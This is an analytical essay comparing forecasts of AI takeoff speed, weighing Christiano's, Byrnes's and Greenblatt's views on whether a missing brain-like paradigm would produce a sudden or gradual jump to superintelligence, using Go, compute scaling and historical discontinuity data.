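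An industry researcher went further in *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017). The researcher thought that people in the mid-1950s with modern hardware and data would have reached roughly the 2017 state of the art within ten to twenty years. The example was backpropagation, which works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error. Researchers had it decades before computers were fast enough to make it useful.

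In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes the opposing view, that any machine learning task has a very large number of possible improvements. On this view, they take many thousands of person-years to find and together make the method orders of magnitude more efficient.

The two views are closer than they sound. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition over seven years. If Christiano's students ended up three years behind that trend, they would need about five times as much compute as the leaders. That would be a respectable result for 60 person-years, but a lot of the progress would still have come from everyone else. The history of language models doesn't settle the question either. Byrnes reads it as modest support for Christiano's side, but according to Epoch AI, published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from 1.1-fold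 to 300-fold.

The starting date also matters. By 1990, backpropagation and the basic ideas behind the networks that later won image contests were prominent. Christiano was less willing to bet on students from the 1970s. His claim is about how fast people can develop an approach once they have its main ideas, and it doesn't address how long it takes to find them.

### Byrnes's brain-like paradigm

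Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects that language models will never reach superintelligence but that a different basic approach will. The main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million units with broadly the same structure, and the instructions for growing it fit into a small genome. People with that one design invented farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the cortex's layers do, but nobody has turned any of them into a program of much practical use. So there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has worked out.

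*Headroom for AI development* gives other examples of abilities that take far less data or compute than Transformers need, including the human ability to learn a language. These examples are good evidence that there is headroom, but they don't help much in predicting how long researchers will take to find the better method or how quickly they could improve it afterwards.

Byrnes guesses that once a brain-like system does something impressive that language models can't, superintelligence would be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. Thirty person-years is ten people working for three years. The AI 2027 scenario, a detailed forecast based on language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the change to take at most two years and doesn't rule out that it could all happen within a single training run.

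Language models become useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go without studying human games. It would look unimpressive for most of its development, because any flaw that kept it from superintelligence would probably also keep it from using language or doing useful research. Most of the work would therefore happen before anyone outside the field noticed. After that, developers could add more artificial neurons, run the system faster, or make copies that share what they learn.

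Byrnes also thinks the new method would need little compute, perhaps a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. That is about 2 × 10²² operations. At the speed and rental price of Karpathy's nanochat run, eight H100s would perform them in two months for about $34,000. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that, so a shortage of chips wouldn't slow anyone down.

Byrnes argues that anyone who expects gradual progress has to name a bottleneck that would let the system do impressive work but keep it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of research. Byrnes can't think of one. This is a fair challenge, but failing to think of a bottleneck isn't strong evidence that there is none. For example, hardly anyone suspected the flaw in Kaplan's recipe for training language models until the Chinchilla results two years later. Byrnes presents the figure of 0 to 30 as a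 rough guess, and no data support it.

### Why the same premise leads to opposite forecasts

Byrnes mostly agrees with Christiano in the argument about graduate students. Both think that when people know what they are trying to do in machine learning, they soon get close to the best that the available hardware and data allow.

From this Christiano concludes that AI will improve fairly smoothly, because hardware and data grow smoothly. In his view, weaker systems will have transformed the world well before anyone builds superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents him as the leading advocate of this position, though he still gave a sudden takeoff about one chance in three. ("Takeoff" is the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it.)

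Byrnes adds the assumption that a key idea is still missing. On this view, when researchers find it, the world will already have far more hardware than the new method needs, and the same quick development will take the method straight past human level.

A simple example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose researchers always get within a factor of two of the best possible efficiency after two years of work. If they already have all the main ideas and only compute grows, at fourfold a year, then progress is also about fourfold a year. If a new idea makes a 10,000-fold improvement possible, they achieve a 5,000-fold improvement in two years, or about 70-fold a year.

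So evidence that machine learning researchers work quickly doesn't favour either forecast. The choice between them depends on whether an important idea is missing. A participant in the 2018 discussion recalled asking Christiano how many nontrivial insights separated the field from superintelligence. Christiano answered "plausibly zero or one" and added that there had been none since the 1980s. That answer is compatible with both forecasts, since a smooth takeoff fits zero remaining insights and Byrnes's forecast fits one.

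*Brains and backprop* suggests looking to neuroscience. If brains learn by backpropagation, evolution and engineers have found the same solution, and there is probably no better method to find. If brains could have evolved backpropagation but use something else, there probably is a better method. Neuroscientists used to object to the idea that brains use backpropagation because the brain's connections carry signals in only one direction, whereas backpropagation sends errors back along the same connections. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues weakened this objection by showing that networks can learn even when the errors return along fixed random connections. Something like backpropagation is therefore possible in a brain, but the result doesn't show that brains use it. Even if they do, their advantage over artificial networks may come from something else, such as how they represent objects.

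One reader of Byrnes's essay noted that several newer designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, roughly match Transformers without clearly beating them, which suggests that the choice of algorithm isn't what limits AI. But these designs all learn in much the same way from much the same text, so they may share a limitation that a brain-like method would avoid.

### Weak versions, big computers and hybrids

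Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the most detailed reply to Byrnes. He expects researchers to have a poor version of any new paradigm before a good one, and to get the poor version working first on a very large cluster of chips. He thinks somebody will train a system that automates large parts of AI research, using a much bigger machine, more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

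This also gives Byrnes the bottleneck he asked for. Greenblatt expects that the early algorithm will be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain and that improving it will take a good while. By Byrnes's figures, a version a thousand times less efficient than the finished one would need as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. If early versions work at all, big companies could therefore use one long before small groups could.

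Greenblatt doesn't think a simple core implies quick development. He says the core of a modern language model could be explained in about 30 pages, yet it took many years of research to develop. Byrnes replied in a later note that the long series of improvements to language models came from their dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like system wouldn't share. That reply depends on the estimate that the new method needs very little compute.

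They also disagree about hybrids. Greenblatt expects developers to combine early versions of a new paradigm with language models, which would blend its gains into the existing trend. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way, because a language model trained on a puzzling remark learns to produce it in the same context, whereas a person who hears it asks what it means. If the hybrid did no better than existing models, the 30 person-years wouldn't have started yet. Byrnes also doubts there is much to add to language models, since developers already use the other learning methods that neuroscientists have found in the brain. Greenblatt answers that developers only need to find some way to exploit human data, whether or not the brain learns that way.

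Past cases mostly support Greenblatt here. Stockfish's neural network and the lookup table in the NanoGPT speedrun were both additions to existing methods. In Go, the first AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, and the stronger, self-taught AlphaGo Zero came later. Hybrids make progress smoother as long as they come first, even if they aren't the best systems.

### What Go suggests about the human range

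Byrnes compares AI progress at human level to AlphaZero, where getting the program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work but making it superhuman takes little more. Greenblatt objects that programs took many years to pass through the human range in both chess and Go. Both are right, since the field as a whole took decades to pass through that range, while AlphaGo Zero did so in less than two days of training.

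In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt used AlphaGo Zero's training run to estimate how much ability extra compute adds. Between the 15th and 40th hours of training, its rating rose from 2,400, about the level of the thousandth best human, to 4,000, somewhat above the best. Slightly under three times as much compute therefore added about 1.9 standard deviations of ability. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's abilities vary. A player two standard deviations above the median is better than about 98 per cent of players.) At that rate, ten times as much compute would add about four standard deviations.

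He lowered this to between two and four, because a single run can make progress look faster than it was. For instance, the program's final version was larger and seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings.

Suppose a strong amateur is two standard deviations above the median player, and a strongly superhuman program is 7.5 above it, or about three beyond the best human. A program then has to gain 5.5 standard deviations to go from strong amateur to strongly superhuman. The table shows how much extra compute this takes under different estimates, and how many years that would take if compute kept growing fourfold a year, as it has recently, and algorithms didn't improve.

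| Basis of the estimate | Standard deviations per tenfold compute | Extra compute | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models in exams and contests | 1 | 320,000-fold | 9 |
| Greenblatt's best guess for AI research | 1.2 | 38,000-fold | 8 |
| AlphaGo Zero, low | 2 | 560-fold | 5 |
| AlphaGo Zero, high | 4 | 24-fold | 2 |
| Human brain size, high | 6 | 8-fold | 1.5 |

The top row comes from comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams that people also take, and from comparing three of OpenAI's reasoning models in programming and mathematics contests. Greenblatt's best guess applies to AI that already matches top human researchers, and assumes some of the gain goes into running more and faster copies. The bottom row uses the finding that people whose brains are 12 per cent larger score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in brain size equals about 20 successive increases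 of 12 per cent. Greenblatt doesn't put much weight on this estimate, since age and genes may affect both brain size and test scores.

The years in the last column apply only to a method that already uses the world's largest machines. If a new method first works on eight chips, even a 560-fold increase takes only about 4,500 chips, and the leading companies have far more than that. They could cross the whole human range as soon as they decided to try. Greenblatt expects a long crossing and Byrnes a short one, largely because Greenblatt expects the method to start on a big machine and Byrnes expects a small one.

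Go is also unusually well suited to rapid progress, whatever the starting point. It has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise on its own without limit. Running a company or a laboratory offers no comparable way to practise.

Byrnes also compared today's language models to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that this analogy suggests a different future from the one Byrnes describes. The older programs were already good players, so language models would similarly do much of the world's intellectual work before a new paradigm, trained with vast computing resources, overtook the best humans over a year or two.

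### One idea or twenty?

Another reader objected that the brain may depend on 20 or so separate innovations. Evolution proceeds by small steps and keeps only what helps, so each must have been useful when it appeared. Researchers who had found a few of them would have an AI that was very expensive to run, or about as capable as an unskilled person. They would still have to discover the rest, and each could be hard.

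If each of the 20 innovations doubles efficiency, together they multiply it by about a million. Researchers who had found ten of them would still need about a thousand times as much compute as the finished method, which is the gap Greenblatt describes. Each further discovery would halve the compute needed, and outsiders would see steady progress.

Byrnes replied that this doesn't affect the claim. He said a brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but it won't do anything that language models can't as long as important parts are missing, so the 30 person-years start only when researchers are nearly finished. The reader then asked why there should be a lot of work before that threshold and hardly any after it.

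Another commenter defended Byrnes by comparing brains to steam engines. Engineers developed steam engines from simpler machines that also worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain might likewise have nothing that works until they finish, even though evolution had working brains along the way. The commenter also suggested that rat brains may already use all the fundamental ideas, and that the step to humans was mostly a matter of size.

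In McNerney and colleagues' terms, this is a disagreement about how much the parts of the design depend on one another. Efficiency should improve steadily if the parts are largely independent, but it will stay flat for a long time and then jump if nothing works until all of them are present. If they are independent, partial copies of the brain's methods should already be slightly better than standard ones at some tasks, which researchers can check now. Byrnes calls the existing simulations unimpressive toys. That fits his account, but it would also be expected if all the current theories were wrong.

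The person who raised the objection conceded that one innovation could be worth far more than the other 19 combined. In that case the number of innovations doesn't matter much, and the forecast depends on whether the valuable one comes early or late.

### How rare sudden jumps are

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make a sudden leap that could have come many years earlier. He gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

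The best data on this come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). AI Impacts collected 38 historical trends, mostly ones it thought likely to contain jumps, and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by two a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

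Ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century's progress. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one such jump. On average, one occurred in about one year in a thousand, or roughly 1 per cent of decades. Since the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, such jumps are probably rarer in technology in general. They found no jump of even ten years in chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018, or in AlexNet's error rate, although they had only two earlier years of results to compare AlexNet with.

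Jumps of over a century of progress, including less clear ones, appeared in 11 of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its job, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day. Six is a small number, but the pattern makes sense, because one can build a gigantic ship by spending enough money, as Isambard Kingdom Brunel did with the *Great Eastern*, without making it useful. If AI resembles the cotton trend, a new paradigm could break one benchmark record by a wide margin long before it changed how much useful work AI does.

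*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events and some likely causes. The largest in physical terms was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice as powerful as TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a newly discovered source of energy, and the US government spent the equivalent of $23 billion developing them. Byrnes's scenario also involves a new principle, but not such large spending.

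The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, may be a better guide to an unexplored line of research. It was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been improving steadily for 16 years, but that progress didn't show in Atlantic crossing times until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Byrnes's brain-like system could likewise improve gradually on toy problems for years before it does anything that language models can't. People who followed the toy problems would then be much less surprised than everyone else.

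These data would also leave out a field that was stuck for lack of an idea and then caught up. AI Impacts (2019) doesn't count it as a jump when a trend stalls for a century and then makes up all the missing progress at once. The low frequency of jumps is good evidence against sudden leaps far ahead of the trend, but weaker evidence against long plateaus that end abruptly.

### When the missing idea might come

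In his May 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated how soon a new AI paradigm might arrive. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Transformers were nine years old and deep learning, which he dated to 2010, was 16, so he put the median wait at another nine years for something as important as transformers and 16 for something on the scale of deep learning.

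Under this rule, something that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting another t years. For Transformers, the chance of lasting three more years is 9/12, or 75 per cent, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that something comparable arrives sooner. For deep learning, the chance of a comparable advance reaches 25 per cent after about five years. Alexander concluded that even people who think AI needs a new paradigm should take seriously the possibility of getting it within three to five years. But the formula also gives a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance comparable to Transformers, and the same chance of waiting more than 48 years for one comparable to deep learning.

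A rule that uses only age can't support much more than a wide range like this. Alexander thinks the rule may underestimate the speed of progress, because the number of researchers has grown so quickly and AI can now help them. Byrnes arrived at a similar range of 5 to 25 years, based on a personal sense of the field.

Alexander also thinks a new paradigm might hardly disturb the trend. AI companies have little reason to risk new approaches while larger language models keep getting better. If the models stopped improving, companies would try existing proposals, and progress would continue from where language models had left off, at about the same rate. Elsewhere in the essay, however, he points out that the companies could immediately give a new method as much compute as their largest models use. If the method were also 100 times more efficient, its first big training run would be worth about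 two years of recent progress at once. The trend would continue smoothly only if the new method were barely better than the old one when companies switched.

In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used in 2025 as an analogy for a missing idea. He had asked why, if rewards produce discoveries, nobody had solved this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which carried a million-dollar prize. He took it as an example of a problem that can stay open for a long time despite large rewards, and whose solution might still turn out to be simple.

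The logic of the analogy still holds. The hypothesis was open for 167 years, so able people can fail for a long time at a problem even when somebody can find a solution. The proof is weak evidence about whether such solutions tend to be simple, since the first proof of a theorem is often longer than it needs to be.

Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools, like search engines and programming software, while people discovered the new paradigm. That is harder to believe now that AI has helped to settle several of the most famous problems in mathematics. If AI systems can also supply missing ideas in AI research, the new paradigm may arrive much sooner than the age of the field suggests, and it would arrive in a world that already has very capable AI. Byrnes had considered this possibility and didn't think it mattered much, because his main concern is what happens after the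 new paradigm arrives.

Mathematics provides limited evidence about AI research, however, because a proof is much easier to check than a new learning algorithm. A theorem also has no weak version that gradually improves, so the Riemann proof isn't evidence about how quickly a new paradigm would develop after its discovery.

### Three kinds of unexplored line

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all unexplored research alike. Forecasts should differ depending on whether a line of research is unexplored because nobody has bothered with it, because computers or data aren't yet good enough, or because it depends on an idea nobody has had.

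| Why nobody has made progress | Likely early progress | What helps most | Past example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect, with the tools ready | Fast, then slower | More people or AI agents | RSA records in 2026 |
| Too little compute or data | Steady, at the pace of the machines | Larger machines, more data | Gallager's codes |
| A missing idea | Almost none, then perhaps a jump | Many different attempts | Reaching the Shannon limit before 1993 |

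Christiano's thought experiment applies most directly to neglected lines of research. His students had everything they needed except the AI research itself. There may be many such opportunities, since many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed little compute. If Alexander is right that companies avoid new approaches while the old one still produces gains, neglected ideas should also be accumulating. But researchers have probably tried some of them, got poor results and published nothing, so the average neglected idea is likely to be worse than those in the catalogue.

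A line of research that needs more compute to become competitive can look hopeless in small tests. Suppose a new method is 100 times less efficient than the current one at 10¹⁸ operations, but its relative efficiency improves by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute, as that of Transformers did against LSTMs. At 10²⁰ operations it is still 17 times less efficient, and most laboratories would have dropped it. It matches the current method just after 10²³ operations. If compute then grows fourfold a year, the new method needs more than four further years to become ten times more efficient than the current one. Once in use, such a method should therefore overtake gradually, with plenty of warning. But if everybody ignores it until long after it could have matched the current method, the first large test would reveal several years of progress at once.

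Some people think brain-like AI is already close to this point. One commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that a person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. Many groups will be able to run experiments on that scale for the first time. Even so, the commenter put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at about 20 per cent if progress in language models stalled. That seems reasonable, because researchers would also need to know which algorithms to run.

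When a line of research is missing an idea, past progress gives hardly any information about when that idea will come. Extra effort helps mainly by adding variety, and a thousand agents that try the same few published methods may add very little variety. Once the idea comes, the line becomes one of the other two kinds. Byrnes expects it to become a neglected line with the tools ready, so that a small team could finish the work on a few chips, while Greenblatt expects it to become a line that is short of compute, in which only the largest companies can use the early versions.

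These forecasts imply different warning signs. If Greenblatt is right, a clumsy and very expensive system should appear on a large cluster at least a year before a cheap one, and outside evaluators would have time to test it. If Byrnes is right, the last sign beforehand will be a few obscure papers about toy problems.
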